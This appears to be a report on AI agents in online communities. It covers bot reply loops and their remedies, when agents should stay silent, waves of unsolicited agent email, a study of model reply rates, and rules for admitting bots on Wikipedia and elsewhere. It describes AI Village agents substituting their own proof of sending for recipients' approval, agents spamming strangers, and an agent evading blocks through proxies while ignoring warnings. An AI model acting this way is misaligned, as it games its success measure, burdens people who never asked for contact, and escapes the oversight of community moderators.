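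The model leaves out a lot. Real agents do not answer at random, and a direct question attracts more replies than a passing remark. An agent that wakes every half hour may respond to ten messages with one comment, which lowers the number. People can revive a thread that has died out. Agents that remember the thread may reply less as it gets longer, whereas the model treats the hundredth message like the first. The number also doesn't measure quality, so it can be the same for a productive discussion and a pointless one.

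### How the remedies compare

Most remedies remove one of the three conditions. Nobody tested the remedies on these loops, so the last two columns of this table are inferences about what would have happened, except where a remedy was in use.

| Remedy | Condition it removes | Mathbot and FrescoBot | Ash and Flux's relay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring automated messages | Matching trigger | No effect, since neither bot answered messages | Prevents it |
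| Opt-out tag on a page | Matching trigger | Ends it on tagged pages | Does not apply |
| Shared register | Matching trigger | Ends it if both bots take the link format from the register | No effect |
| Memory of past actions | Missing memory | Reveals it, and ends it if a rule uses the record | No effect alone |
| Cap on length | Missing stopping rule | Ends it at the cap | Ends it at the cap |
| Back-off (growing delays) | None | Slows it more each round | Slows it more each round |
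| Rate limit | None | No effect | Little effect unless very strict |
| Handover to a person | Missing stopping rule | Ended it in 2012 | Possible, but the agents stopped first |

### Ignoring automated messages

The designers of chat and email systems dealt with reply loops long before language models. One of Internet Relay Chat's two main commands for sending text, NOTICE, is meant for automatic messages. Kalt (2000), in *Internet Relay Chat*, set the rule that software must never reply automatically to a notice. If all bots send their output as notices and follow the rule, no bot can trigger an automatic reply from another. Kalt listed programs controlled by "an AI" among the typical users of the command. Matrix, a newer chat protocol, has a message type with the same rule, and apps are supposed to display such messages differently from those people write.

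Automatic email replies can also keep answering each other, for example when two people are both on holiday. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004) proposed that software label its automatic messages with a field called Auto-Submitted, and that automatic responders not answer messages with that label. It added backup rules because some programs would omit the label. An automatic reply can carry an empty return address, so that another responder has nowhere to send an answer. A holiday notice should go to the same sender at most once every seven days, and only if the original message named the absent person as a recipient.

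Moore also wanted to prevent what programmers call sorcerer's apprentice mode, in which each message causes several others, giving a reproduction number greater than 1. He recommended that a responder write to no more than one address for each message it receives, which keeps the number at 1 or below, provided the address isn't a mailing list. The weekly limit lowers it further.

These rules depend on accurate labels. Moore acknowledged that email addresses are easy to forge, so his measures could limit the damage from attacks but not prevent them. A language-model agent that posts through an ordinary forum account may have no machine-readable label, in which case other agents can't tell that they should ignore it.

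Even with perfect labels, the rule of ignoring all automated messages prevents agents from working together. In May 2026, Telegram announced replies between bots so that developers could build workflows out of autonomous agents (*Guest AI Bots, Bot-to-Bot Chats, Chat Automation, Custom AI Styles*). Its instructions for developers warn that this can create infinite reply loops (*Bot-to-bot communication*). On Moltbook, where the legitimate users are agents, an agent that followed the rule couldn't reply to any legitimate user.

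As a compromise, an agent can be set to answer other bots only when they mention it by name. OpenClaw supports this on some chat platforms. Far fewer agents can then reply to each message, but two agents that keep mentioning each other can still loop.

### Opt-out tags and shared registers

Edit loops need a different way of removing the trigger, because the bots are responding to the state of a page. Editors can, for example, add a tag that marks the page as off limits to bots. A tag on Mathbot's 54 lists would have kept FrescoBot from editing them, and readers would have lost almost nothing.

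Tags become harder to justify when the other bot's work matters to someone. In the longer dispute over Mathbot's lists, a tag would have granted the exception Mathbot's developer wanted, but the other developers thought lists for the mathematics volunteers did not belong among the encyclopedia's articles at all. A tag also blocks useful repairs, including ones nobody foresaw when adding it.

With a shared register, agents look up the answer in one place instead of each keeping its own version. Wikidata served as the register for links between language editions of Wikipedia. Addbot looked up each article there and deleted only the old links that Wikidata already included.

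A register takes a lot of work to build, and the communities involved have to agree to use it. One wrong entry can affect every agent that relies on it. A register is also of little use if agents take their instructions from different places, as RussBot and Cydebot did. If agents use a register to claim tasks, the claims should expire, or an agent that crashes will block the others from its unfinished work.

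### Remembering past actions

An editing bot can keep a record of its changes and check whether another account has already undone the same change. On English Wikipedia, only 3,583 of the 244,793 reverts between bots on articles came from pairs that had reverted each other more than twice on the same page. If bots had stopped at that point and asked a person, very little work would have been interrupted. Some of those interruptions would have been unnecessary, such as those over the notices on a page that administrators often lock and unlock.

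An agent that answers questions should record which messages it has answered rather than which people. Moore's weekly limit for holiday notices requires only a list of addresses and dates, because every notice says the same thing. Under that limit, someone with a new question would have to wait a week for an answer.

Language-model agents can also store too much. Shapira and colleagues report that when one of the researchers asked the agents Doug and Mira to remember all their conversations with her, each created a file that grew with every exchange, and neither told their owner about the storage burden. Storing only message numbers and dates would take up much less space. The record should also be kept where the program checks it automatically, like the unread flag in an inbox, because notes in a conversation can disappear when the program compresses that conversation.

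### Caps, back-off and rate limits

The simplest stopping rule is a cap on the length of an exchange. When one OpenClaw agent messages another directly, OpenClaw lets them alternate for up to 5 turns by default, and an operator can raise this to 20. The agent that receives the first message can end the exchange early with a fixed reply. Discussions within an OpenClaw group are limited to 4 rounds and 32 turns, and they stop sooner if every agent passes.

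A cap cuts off useful exchanges along with useless ones, however close the agents are to an answer. Two agents working out why a program crashes may need a sixth turn. A cap may also fail to stop agents that start again in a new thread. OpenClaw ties its group limit to the message that started the discussion, so a message that starts a new discussion gets a new allowance.

Scheduled jobs also need an end, which Flux's job to check for messages from Ash lacked. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* describes an alternative in Claude Code, its programming assistant. Instead of checking repeatedly, one session can ask another to notify it once when the other finishes its work. The request expires after 12 hours.

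Back-off means waiting longer before each new reply. Suppose an agent waits one minute before its first reply to another agent and doubles the wait each time. In nine days it would send 13 replies, whereas an agent that always waited one minute would send almost 13,000. Back-off works even if only one of the two agents uses it, because the exchange can go no faster than the slower agent. However, a genuine question late in the exchange may go unanswered for days. An operator can reset the delay whenever a person joins in, although that also lets the loop speed up again.

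On chat platforms, OpenClaw's main protection is a rate limit. By default, according to *Bot loop protection*, two bots can exchange 20 messages within 60 seconds, and if they exceed this, the program blocks their exchanges for the next 60 seconds. This can end a fast loop, because a bot that never receives a message has nothing to answer. But two bots that exchange one message every five seconds stay under the limit and could exchange more than 17,000 in a day. In June 2026, OpenClaw described the guard as preventing two bots from answering each other indefinitely. OpenClaw now describes it more accurately, as a limit on rapid exchanges that lets slower ones continue.

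The guard also has to identify which accounts are bots. On Telegram, when a bot posts in the name of a channel, the message does not identify the bot as its author, so the limit does not apply to two bots that post only this way.

Claude Code limits how often one session can message another, drops identical messages that arrive close together and queues no more than 50 messages. Anthropic concludes that a loop between two sessions therefore stops on its own. That is plausible for fast or repetitive loops, but a slow exchange with changing wording might pass all three checks. Language models vary their wording easily, so a check for identical messages will catch them less often than it catches scripted bots.

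These filters can also discard messages that matter. Earlier versions of Claude Code reported some messages as sent even though the receiving session had dropped them, so the sender had no reason to try again. Newer versions tell the sender when they refuse a message and suggest combining messages or waiting. OpenClaw's *Tool-loop detection* can also detect an agent that repeats the same tool call, but it is off by default because strict settings can block legitimate repetition, such as checking whether a long job has finished.

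### Handing over to a person

People ended both of the Wikipedia loops described above. Unlike the automatic remedies, a person can find out why the agents disagree. A cap would have stopped AnomieBOT and CyberBot II, but the references might have stayed broken until someone fixed the bug.

Handing a decision to people takes up their time, and they sometimes make mistakes. Flux's owner shut down an agent over a loop that did not exist. People may also be away when an agent needs them. Under some permission settings, Claude Code holds a message from another session until the user approves it. By default, it drops the message if nobody responds within five minutes, which is safe but may lose something useful.

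The biggest weakness is that someone has to notice the loop first. An agent can help by alerting its operator when it has made the same change several times, and by naming the page and the account that keeps undoing the change. If Mathbot had sent such a report the third time it restored the same links, its developer would probably have heard about FrescoBot by the summer of 2010, more than two years before the loop ended.

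## When an agent should stay silent

An agent that avoids loops can still post too much, because each comment takes time from everyone who reads it. Writing the comment costs almost nothing. iLands is a platform where people create agents that look for paid work. Its founder, Kaixin Tang, said that the average agent there uses about 23 cents of computing a day, in a statement that the journalist Smith (2026) reposted. If people's time is worth $20 an hour, 23 cents buys about 40 seconds of it, so an agent that takes up a minute of other people's time each day costs them more than its operator spends on computing.

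An agent should therefore contribute only if the expected benefit to readers exceeds the total time they would spend reading the contribution. Suppose someone on a forum asks why a photo app keeps crashing, and 400 people will open the thread. The agent drafts an answer that takes 30 seconds to read, so posting it would take up 200 minutes of reading time. Eight of the readers have the problem, and a correct answer would save each of them 20 minutes, while a wrong one would waste 10 minutes of each person's time. If the agent has a 75% chance of being right, the expected benefit is 0.75 × 160 − 0.25 × 80 = 100 minutes. That is half the total reading time, so the agent should not post the answer.

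A shorter answer might be worth posting. If the agent can say the same thing in a message that takes 10 seconds to read, the total reading time falls to 67 minutes. A private message to the person who asked would take 30 seconds to read and save an expected 12.5 minutes, if that person accepts such messages.

The rule counts only time, not annoyance or the effort of working out whether the sender is a person. The benefit also depends on what others have already written, since a second correct answer to the same question helps almost nobody.

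### Why agents overrate their own messages

The agent has to estimate most of these numbers itself. If it put its accuracy at 95% and the number of affected readers at 20, it would calculate a benefit of 370 minutes and post the long answer. Errors in the other direction don't make up for this, because an agent that underrates a useful comment doesn't post it, so the comments readers see are skewed toward the ones it overrates.

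A useless comment becomes more likely as more agents read a thread. If 20 agents read a thread and each independently has a 10% chance of mistaking its own useless comment for a useful one, there is an 88% chance that at least one will post.

Agents also get little feedback, because most people who dislike a message ignore it. AI Village, a project in which the non-profit Sage lets language-model agents pursue open-ended goals, had this problem in December 2025. The organisers asked ten agents to do as many random acts of kindness as they could in a week, and counted an act only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

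According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the agents checked something easier by developing a procedure for proving that each thank-you email had been sent. On the first day, Claude Opus sent 11 emails and Claude Haiku sent 24. Opus also worked out how to get a developer's email address from GitHub, where most open-source projects keep their code, even if the developer's profile hid it. By Christmas Day the tally had reached 157 acts, with one confirmed warm reply, from a chair-caning business in Canada. The agents did not treat the lack of other replies as a reason to stop. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote AI Digest's account from the project's records, and AI Digest warns that it may contain mistakes, but the complaints that followed are well documented.

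Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, replied only "Stop." The developer Dan Abramov wrote that spamming people was not a kindness and asked for confirmation that the agents had discussed it. Gizmodo reported that Rob Pike, one of the designers of the language Go, was furious. Willison, who traced Pike's email to AI Village, argued that a thank-you note from an AI system can't feel meaningful. If he is right, such an email has almost no benefit, and making it polite or short would not make it worth sending.

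The goal was partly to blame because it rewarded volume. Adam Binksmith, Sage's director, defended the experiment as a way to observe how agents approach open-ended goals. The experiment showed that requiring recipients' approval has no effect if the agents can replace it with their own measure.

### Polite contact on a larger scale

The iLands agents had a stronger reason to write to strangers. An agent is suspended when it runs out of tokens, the platform's unit of computing, so it has to find customers. Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026) reports that more than 81,000 agents were active in late September, two months after the platform opened.

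Jeff Sebo, who studies AI consciousness at New York University, received about 40 of the agents' emails in a week. Nearly all began by mentioning his research, and most went on to ask for money in some form, he told Koebler and Maiberg (2026) in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*. Some arrived within half an hour of each other. Tang apologised, said that a review had found no platform instruction or human orchestration behind the emails, and acknowledged that this did not lessen the burden on recipients. Any one of these emails might have been worth a minute of Sebo's time, but the fortieth almost certainly wasn't, and the agent that sent it had no way to check how many he had already received.

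A single public comment can be enough to attract unsolicited messages from agents. The makers of DB Pro, a database tool, mentioned it in a Hacker News thread with more than a thousand comments. Two agents then found the company's address and wrote to offer research and marketing help. Both said they were AI, and the first had studied the product.

Other agents contacted people about problems they had met online. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* (September 2026), the security expert Schneier published two such emails. The first agent said it had 24 hours to raise $4.75 to $10. It had tried to register on four servers of the social network Mastodon, most servers of the discussion network Lemmy, and several other sites, and it listed what had stopped it at each. The second agent had read the sign-up questions of 257 Lemmy servers and applied to none, because the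 questions were there to keep software out, but it still emailed Schneier. He thought both emails read like AI, but acknowledged that a person might have been posing as an agent.

Administrators spend time even on applications they reject. Szell (2026), who helps run the Mastodon server datasci.social, reported in August that attempted sign-ups by AI bots had risen by more than 1,000% within weeks. Kingsbury's *The Future of Forums is Lies, I Guess* describes plausible applications, probably from a marketing campaign, to a small server. Well-meant applications would take as much work to screen as this ordinary spam. Kingsbury wrote of having neither the time nor the emotional energy for such screening, when a wrong decision could cut a real person off from a niche community (quoted in Willison, 2025).

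Code submissions create even more work for the recipient. A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, and a volunteer has to understand it, test it and often maintain it afterwards. A fix that an agent writes in two minutes can easily take half an hour to review. After the complaints about their emails, the AI Village agents began preparing open-source contributions as a more considerate alternative. The organisers also ruled out unrequested pull requests and comments on GitHub, and the agents stopped.

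### How often models decline to reply

In *Toward Agentic Governance*, Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) measured how often language models choose silence. They collected about 71,000 pairs of a forum post and a reply that challenged it, from nine communities on Reddit and Moltbook. Each model played the original poster and could answer the challenge properly, acknowledge it briefly or decline to respond. They tested Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Codex (a coding agent), and four smaller models that anyone can download: gpt-oss-20B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B.

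One of their five experiments compared how often models declined to answer challenges under different instructions. The table gives the percentage of challenges each model declined when it had no policy, when a policy allowed it to ignore bad-faith or off-topic challenges, and when it was ordered to decline.

| Model | No policy | May ignore poor challenges | Ordered to decline |
|---|---|---|---|
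| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5 | 66.5 | 93.5 |
| Codex | 12.3 | 40.6 | 100 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.2 | 40.9 | 100 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3 | 31.7 | 100 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.0 | 33.4 | 99.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.2 |

With no policy, GPT-5.5 declined to reply 40.5% of the time and GPT-5.4 12.6%. Adding a sentence or two about which challenges deserve an answer made five of the six models quieter but had no effect on Llama (middle column). Even a direct order to stay silent did not always work (last column). The team read ten of the replies that Llama had apparently written against orders, and five were explanations of why it would not respond, which would still add to the messages people have to read on a forum.

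Another experiment gave models an ordinary prompt, a prompt to engage with the challenge, or a prompt that gave the poster explicit permission not to respond. Under the ordinary prompt, Claude Opus 4.7 declined to respond 58.6% of the time, Codex 21.5%, gpt-oss 11.1% and Llama 0.1%. Zhang and colleagues give no separate rates for the permission prompt, so the effect of permission alone is unknown.

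Changing the name of the community had a large effect on how often the models declined to respond. The team kept the posts the same and told the model that they came from one of ten communities. Claude's rate of declining ranged from 42.7% for Moltbook's AI forum to 97.7% for Reddit's r/showerthoughts, gpt-oss's from 9.7% to 75.0%, and Codex's from 0.4% to 27.6%. Averaged over the five labels from each platform, all three models declined less often on Moltbook than on Reddit (65% and 92% for Claude). The prompt asked how a typical user of the community would respond, so the models were predicting users' habits rather than showing good manners. In a community where everyone answers everything, such an agent would do the same.

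The team also compared how often agents declined "visible" and "hidden" challenges. In the hidden version, the prompt withheld the challenge from the model and told it to respond to whatever the user might have written. Claude, running inside Anthropic's coding agent, declined 51.3% of visible challenges and 20.0% of hidden ones, whereas gpt-oss declined 23.6% and 65.9%. Because the model couldn't see the hidden challenges, these results provide little evidence of how agents behave in front of an audience, although the paper presents the comparison as a test of whether it matters that other commenters can see the challenge.

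Over four turns of a Moltbook conversation, Claude's reply rate stayed near 60%, while gpt-oss's fell from 57.8% to 40.5% and Qwen 2.5's rose from 72.5% to 99.8%. A rising rate is undesirable because two such agents could get stuck replying to each other.

Each of these rates depends on the test setup as well as the model. Claude Opus 4.7 declined 7% of challenges from r/buildapc, a forum about building computers, in one test, and 96.9% when another prompt named the same forum. An operator who changes the model, its instructions or the program around it should measure the rate again. The experiments also leave open the main question of whether the models declined the right challenges, because nobody judged whether readers would have been better off with a reply.

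### Teaching an agent when to speak

Earlier systems for group conversation mostly predicted who would speak next from the order of turns or from pauses. *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts* (2025) proposes another method, based partly on a study with 24 participants. While others talk, the agent privately drafts possible contributions, called "thoughts", and rates its motivation to express each one. It speaks when the motivation is high enough and the moment is right. The researchers built the method into a chatbot and a web application, and in tests it did significantly better than existing methods on coherence, apparent intelligence, human likeness and appropriate turn-taking.

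These are qualities of a good conversation partner, and the people in the tests had agreed to have a conversation. *Beyond What to Say* (2026), which applies the method to agents that play the party game Werewolf, gives the rating scale. It rates how much the agent would want to take part, from 1 (it will almost certainly stay silent) to 5 (it will even interrupt someone). At 2, it would speak only during a noticeable pause. This scale suits Werewolf, where a player who says nothing looks suspicious, but an eager agent can score 5 on a comment that no reader needs.

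*DiscussLLM* (2025) trains a model to decide, as a discussion unfolds, whether to stay silent or step in, much as video models learn to narrate the important moments and keep quiet during the rest. Part of the aim is to add value to the discussion, which is closer to what a community needs. But what the model learns depends on who decides which interventions in the training data were valuable.

A designer can use the private draft but replace the agent's rating of its own motivation with three questions: who needs the comment, what would they do differently after reading it, and has someone already said it? A second model could score the answers without seeing the agent's goal. Nobody has tested this on a public forum, and the second model may miss the same problems as the first.

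### Four ways to limit contact

The firmest option is to let an agent speak only when someone addresses it, so it doesn't have to judge whether anyone wants to hear from it. After the complaints, AI Village adopted a version of this rule that barred emails to anyone who had not written first. Like a stopping rule, this limit belongs in the program that handles the agent's messages. Even with this rule, hundreds of people in a public thread may read an answer that only one person asked for, so the agent should still keep it short.

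Draft for approval lets an agent speak first, but the operator must approve each post before anyone else sees it. In the photo app example, the operator would spend 30 seconds to save the forum 200 minutes. The operator also learns how good the agent's judgment is. If they reject 60 of its first 100 drafts, it is not ready to post alone. This protection fails if the operator tires of reading drafts and approves them all.

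A contact budget caps the number of unsolicited messages. It is easy to enforce, but the cap often applies to each agent separately. It has to apply to each recipient and cover all the agents on a platform. If each of the 81,000 agents on iLands could send only one unsolicited email a year, they would still send more than 200 a day, many of them to the same few people. Sebo's 40 emails would have been within that limit if 40 different agents had sent them. Tang said that iLands was considering rate limits and a check for duplicate contact by different agents. It had already added an unsubscribe link, which helps only after the first email has arrived and only with that platform.

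With an opt-in list, an agent contacts only people who have asked for it. After a member of the public suggested the idea, the AI Village agents built a prototype with a help-request form, a consent box and a limit on requests. They did not have approval to launch it by the end of the week, so there is no evidence of how many people would have signed up. A list works well for a recurring service, such as alerts about broken links. It can't reach people who don't know they need help, and a member who signs up does not consent for the rest of a forum.

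The best default for an agent new to a community is to speak only when addressed, and to draft rather than post any message it initiates. A limit on how many messages it can post is a useful backup in case one of these measures fails. Opt-in lists suit agents whose only purpose is to send messages.

### When silence withholds a correction

All four measures will sometimes keep an agent quiet when it is right. The first iLands email Smith received pointed out a real error. His website's "page not found" message repeated the myth that the error code 404 was named after a room at CERN, the physics laboratory. In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), he does not dispute the correction. He was annoyed because it came with a sales pitch and because more than a dozen similar offers followed in three days.

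Some corrections matter much more than this one. If a forum post gives a dangerous dose of a medicine, a ten-second warning takes 67 minutes of attention across 400 readers, and preventing one poisoning is worth far more than that. Damien Charlotin, a reader of Schneier's blog, argued that agents should definitely contact outsiders in some circumstances, such as whistleblowing or seeking legal advice. Under the rule on attention, an agent should speak in such cases, provided it is right.

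When few posts contain errors, even an agent that judges most posts correctly can be wrong in most of its corrections. Suppose an agent checks 1,000 posts, of which 50 contain a mistake. It catches 40 of those but also objects to 5% of the 950 correct posts, or about 48 posts. More than half of its corrections would be wrong, although it judges about 94% of the posts correctly. Each wrong correction takes up readers' time and may persuade some of them of a falsehood.

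An agent that normally speaks only when invited may correct an error uninvited, but only if the error could cause serious harm, the agent can link to a source that readers can check quickly, and nobody has already raised the point. It should post the correction once, where the community takes corrections, and ask for nothing in return. It can send corrections of smaller errors to its operator as drafts. If the operator will be away for a week, the agent needs a second person to alert, because a warning about a dangerous dose is useless if nobody reads it.

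## Permission and local rules: who may let an agent in, and on what terms

The same message can be welcome in one community and insulting in another. In *Botender*, Kuo, Seering and colleagues (2026) had groups of members on six Discord servers design bots for their own use. One group liked to pretend to be their own dogs, so they asked for a bot that would praise or scold them as dogs. Another group's bot answered angry messages in the voice of an old cowboy calming his horse. Either bot would seem cruel on a forum for people facing eviction. The brief, accurate replies that suit most forums would spoil the game on the dog owners' server.

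An operator therefore can't decide how an agent should behave without knowing where it will go. Even within Wikipedia, each language edition can have its own bot policy. The Wikimedia Foundation leaves editorial rules to volunteers, as it explained in tportal's Croatian news report *Izbacili chatbota iz Wikipedije, ovaj počeo prigovarati na blogu*. The German edition restricted the use of AI in February 2026, a month before the English edition adopted its present rule, according to the Greek newspaper Ta Nea's *«Με ανέκριναν!» Κραυγή διαμαρτυρίας από AI agent γιατί το απέκλεισαν* (2026). Permission from editors of the English edition does not cover the same edit in the German one.

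Some expectations are hard to find even for someone who looks. In Fedora's *please document bot account policy*, a contributor to the Fedora Linux project made that request and noticed that a proposed convention, ending a bot's username in "bot", had never been added to the policy. An agent that followed the written policy could still choose a name that regular contributors found misleading.

Language models pick up some local habits from their training data. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, changing only the name of the forum changed how often a model declined to reply. But those forums were mostly large and public, and a model has probably read little or nothing from a server with 50 members. The most reliable way to learn such a community's norms is to ask its members, which many communities require before they let a bot in.

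### How English Wikipedia admits a bot

English Wikipedia has the best-documented admission process. As of May 2024, its bot policy required every bot that edits pages, uploads files or creates accounts to have approval for each task before starting it. The only exceptions were a very small number of test edits in sandboxes (practice pages) and harmless work on the operator's own user pages.

The operator first posts a public request that states exactly what the bot will do, how often it will run and how fast. A request to "replace links to a chemistry database's old address with its new one" could be approved if the operator can link to a discussion where editors agreed they wanted the change, but "improve articles about chemistry" would be too vague. The operator should also be an editor in good standing with experience of that kind of work, so a newcomer who wants to try out an agent would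 not qualify.

Volunteers in the Bot Approvals Group then review the request, and anyone else may comment. The reviewers decide whether the community wants the task done and whether the program does it properly. They can turn down a well-written program because the community doesn't want the task done. When a few people have agreed to a task on a little-read page, arguments have often followed once more editors heard about it, so reviewers often ask operators to announce their plans on the noticeboards of those affected.

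If the request looks sound, a member of the group usually approves a short trial. The operator checks the bot's edits and repairs any mistakes, and the bot must run slowly enough for others to check its edits too. The group can extend the trial if problems arise, or skip it for simple, uncontroversial tasks.

A short trial catches obvious faults but can easily miss rare ones. A bot that gets one edit in a hundred wrong has a 61% chance (0.99⁵⁰) of finishing a 50-edit trial without a mistake, and would then make about 100 mistakes in its next 10,000 edits. The operator of a scripted bot can usually trace a mistake to a line of code and fix every case like it. A language-model agent may make a different mistake each time, so it needs a longer trial and regular checks afterwards.

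An approved bot works from its own account, whose name should make clear that it is automated. The account gets a "bot" flag, which hides its edits by default from the list of recent changes that volunteers patrol, so reviewers who approve a bot are also deciding that it needs less watching than a person. The account may do only its approved tasks, normally at no more than 20 edits a minute, a looser limit than the older norm of one edit every ten seconds.

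The operator is responsible for everything the bot does, including repairing any damage it causes. Anyone who complains should get a prompt and civil answer, normally on Wikipedia itself. The operator may also offer an email address or a GitHub page, but not as a substitute for contact on Wikipedia. The policy advises against using the bot's account to reply to messages about the bot, so the operator should answer personally. Letting a language-model agent handle complaints about itself would be convenient, but it would go against that advice.

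Any administrator may block an account that runs automated tasks without approval, and needn't discuss it first. An approved bot can also be blocked if it misbehaves. Headbomb, an editor quoted in the policy, compares approval to a driving licence, which doesn't entitle the holder to speed. Operators can let other editors stop a bot without blocking it by adding an off switch, such as a page that the bot checks before each run.

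This process has had critics almost since it began. In May 2007 an editor proposed deleting the Bot Approvals Group, calling it a "massive bureaucracy" that seemed to enforce itself. According to *BAG, CU nominations* (2008), an article in Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper, The Signpost, editors kept the group but let anyone with relevant experience join on a trial basis. They ended the trial in February 2008, after a self-nominated member quickly approved a bot that did not follow the rules. One bad approval is weak evidence against open membership, but it illustrates how much the process depends on the care of the people who run it.

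The policy is an awkward fit for language-model agents. It bars unsupervised bots from making context-sensitive changes, meaning edits that would normally need a person's judgment. Exceptions are allowed if the operator can show there will be no false positives, or if editors have agreed to accept some errors, as they have for reverting vandalism. Even correcting spelling counts as context-sensitive, because an apparent misspelling may be a surname or part of a quotation. Most of the work people would want a language model to do depends on context even more than spelling does.

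An agent that can rewrite its own instructions, as OpenClaw agents can, may also drift from the task the group reviewed. To prevent this, the operator would have to lock the files that define the task. Small fixes to an approved bot are usually fine, but larger changes need discussion, and a new task usually needs a new request. Switching language models should arguably count as a larger change, since the trial tested the old one.

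### The March 2026 rule on text from language models

The bot policy governs accounts, while a separate rule governs text from language models, whoever submits it. The first version, a November 2025 guideline that Willison (2025) quoted in full, said only that editors should not use these models to generate new articles from scratch, and did not cover rewriting an existing article. Over the next few months, disputes about generated text took up more and more of administrators' time, and editors "were being overwhelmed", according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*.

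On 20 March 2026 Wikipedia editors adopted a broader rule, which prohibits using language models "to generate or rewrite article content" because such text often violates the site's core content policies (reprinted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*, 2026). Quartz gives the vote as 40 to 2, which is consistent with the discussion among more than 40 editors mentioned in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026).

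The rule has two exceptions. Editors may ask a model to suggest basic copyedits to their own writing and use some of them after review, provided the model adds no new content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language edition if they know that language well enough to check the result.

Both exceptions require human involvement. A model generates everything an autonomous agent writes, and nobody reviews the agent's copyedits before it posts them. A translation agent would need an operator who reads both languages and checks each article, which would make the person the editor and the agent a tool. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing*, a review of 2025 by Wiki Education, which trains new editors, reports that editors on English Wikipedia also may not use generative AI to create images or take part in talk page discussions. An agent that tried to defend its edits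 on a talk page would therefore break another rule.

A model can still help without writing articles. ClueBot NG, which reverts vandalism on Wikipedia, has used a neural network since 2010 to detect damaging edits, but it writes no article text. An agent could also point out problems and leave the editing to people. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, suggested a similar role in AFP's *Wikipedia won’t let AI edit articles, cofounder says*. He did not trust AI to edit directly, but thought agents could alert editors to niche news they would otherwise miss.

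### Agents that edit at a person's pace

Much of the bot policy is about speed and volume, because older bots could do a lot of damage before anyone noticed. People who edit very fast with semi-automated tools may also have to follow the bot rules. Creating pages on a large scale requires approval too. In one discussion, editors did not oppose setting the threshold at "anything more than 25 or 50".

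A language-model agent can do harm well below these limits. Suppose an agent rewrites five paragraphs a day and creates one article a week. It would never come near 20 edits a minute and would take about six months to create 25 articles. By then it would have rewritten about 900 paragraphs, any of which might contain a plausible error. A hundred such agents with different operators would rewrite 500 paragraphs a day, and no single agent would look unusual.

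TomWikiAssist, a language-model agent that editors blocked in March 2026, worked at this kind of pace. Editors had been debating how to deal with AI agents since mid-February. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that some argued the existing rule against bot-like editing already covered such agents, while others replied that an agent can cause concern without editing quickly. Both sides were right. The bot policy requires approval for automated edits at any speed, so a slow agent without approval breaks it. But editors usually detect unapproved bots by their speed, and in this case the volunteers who check new articles recognised the agent by its writing instead.

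Identifying agents by their writing style is unreliable and will probably get harder as models improve. According to Ta Nea, the March rule also warns reviewers not to penalise people merely because their writing resembles a model's. This protects human editors from false accusations but means reviewers need better evidence, such as a citation that does not support the sentence before it. Later in March, editors reported a second suspected agent, which was editing through residential proxies (other people's home internet connections) and ignoring warnings. Neither the approval process nor a speed limit affects an operator who is determined to hide. An operator who means well should still apply for approval, even if the agent edits slowly, because a low speed makes its mistakes harder to notice.

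### Letting members test a bot before it arrives

People can agree on a written description of what a bot should do while imagining different behaviour. Kuo and colleagues built Botender to expose such disagreements before a Discord bot goes live. Members define each of the bot's tasks in ordinary language, with a trigger (when it should respond) and an action (what it should do). Botender then generates test cases, each showing a message that somebody might post and the reply the bot would give.

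Botender looks for three weaknesses in the instructions: ambiguous phrases, wording that is too narrow, and possible harm to the community, such as discouraging people from taking part. For each weakness, one call to a language model finds a suspect phrase, and another writes a message to test it. The draft bot answers the message. A further call checks whether the exchange illustrates the problem, and a selector picks five cases to show.

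The cowboy bot's trigger was "Detect angry or aggressive language". Suppose Botender flags "angry" as ambiguous and writes an example message from a player who is furious because an update deleted a saved game. The bot tells the player to settle down. Some members find this funny, and others think the player deserves sympathy. They vote the reply up or down, discuss it in a linked thread, and might limit the trigger to anger at another member. Botender reruns the saved cases after each change, so members can check whether the new wording has made a reply they liked worse. By default, a change needs three votes in favour before anyone can deploy it.

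In an online experiment, 90 people with experience of online communities each reviewed one of nine sets of bot instructions. They saw five of Botender's cases and five ordinary test cases for the same instructions, in random order. Most thought Botender's set revealed more opportunities to improve the bot. They also rated its individual cases higher on revealing such opportunities (4.1 on average, against 3.5) and on whether people might disagree about the bot's reply (3.9 against 3.2). These differences were statistically significant but modest. The disagreement ratings measure what participants expected, since they shared no community and never saw each other's answers.

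The field study provides better evidence of use. Over five days, 31 people on six servers created 137 proposals, saved 800 test cases and deployed 69 tasks. They agreed strongly that the bot reflected their community's needs, norms and culture (6.1 on a scale from 1 to 7), and more than 96% wanted to keep using Botender. They were more likely to revise a proposal because of the generated cases than for other reasons. However, each participant received $100 and had to create or edit a proposal every day, and each group had to deploy at least three tasks, so the totals don't indicate how much work members would do unasked. Five days is also too short to find out whether members would tire of a joke.

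The larger problem for anyone seeking permission is that few members took part. About 5% of the servers' combined 594 members designed bots for everyone. On the largest server, a student organisation with 429 members, six people did. The other members would also receive the bot's replies but had no vote in Botender. The display can hide disagreement even among those who vote. It counts a case as undecided only if the votes are tied, so a reply that two of five people dislike counts as good. An operator who uses this method should read the cases with split votes and show a few of them to members who had no part in the design.

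### Rules and checks on other platforms

Few communities have an approval process as elaborate as Wikipedia's. Halo Fanon, a wiki for fan fiction about the video game series Halo, lets anyone request approval for a bot on a talk page. If members agree, a staff member flags the account as a bot. The wiki blocks unauthorised bots. Libera.Chat, a network of chat rooms used mainly by open-source projects, leaves the decision to the people who run each room, or channel.

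| Community | Who can admit a bot | How |
|---|---|---|
| English Wikipedia | Bot Approvals Group | Approves one defined task, usually after a trial |
| Halo Fanon | Members | Agree on a talk page, then staff flag the account |
| Libera.Chat | Operators of each channel | Give permission before the bot joins |
| Discord server | Server administrators | Install the bot |

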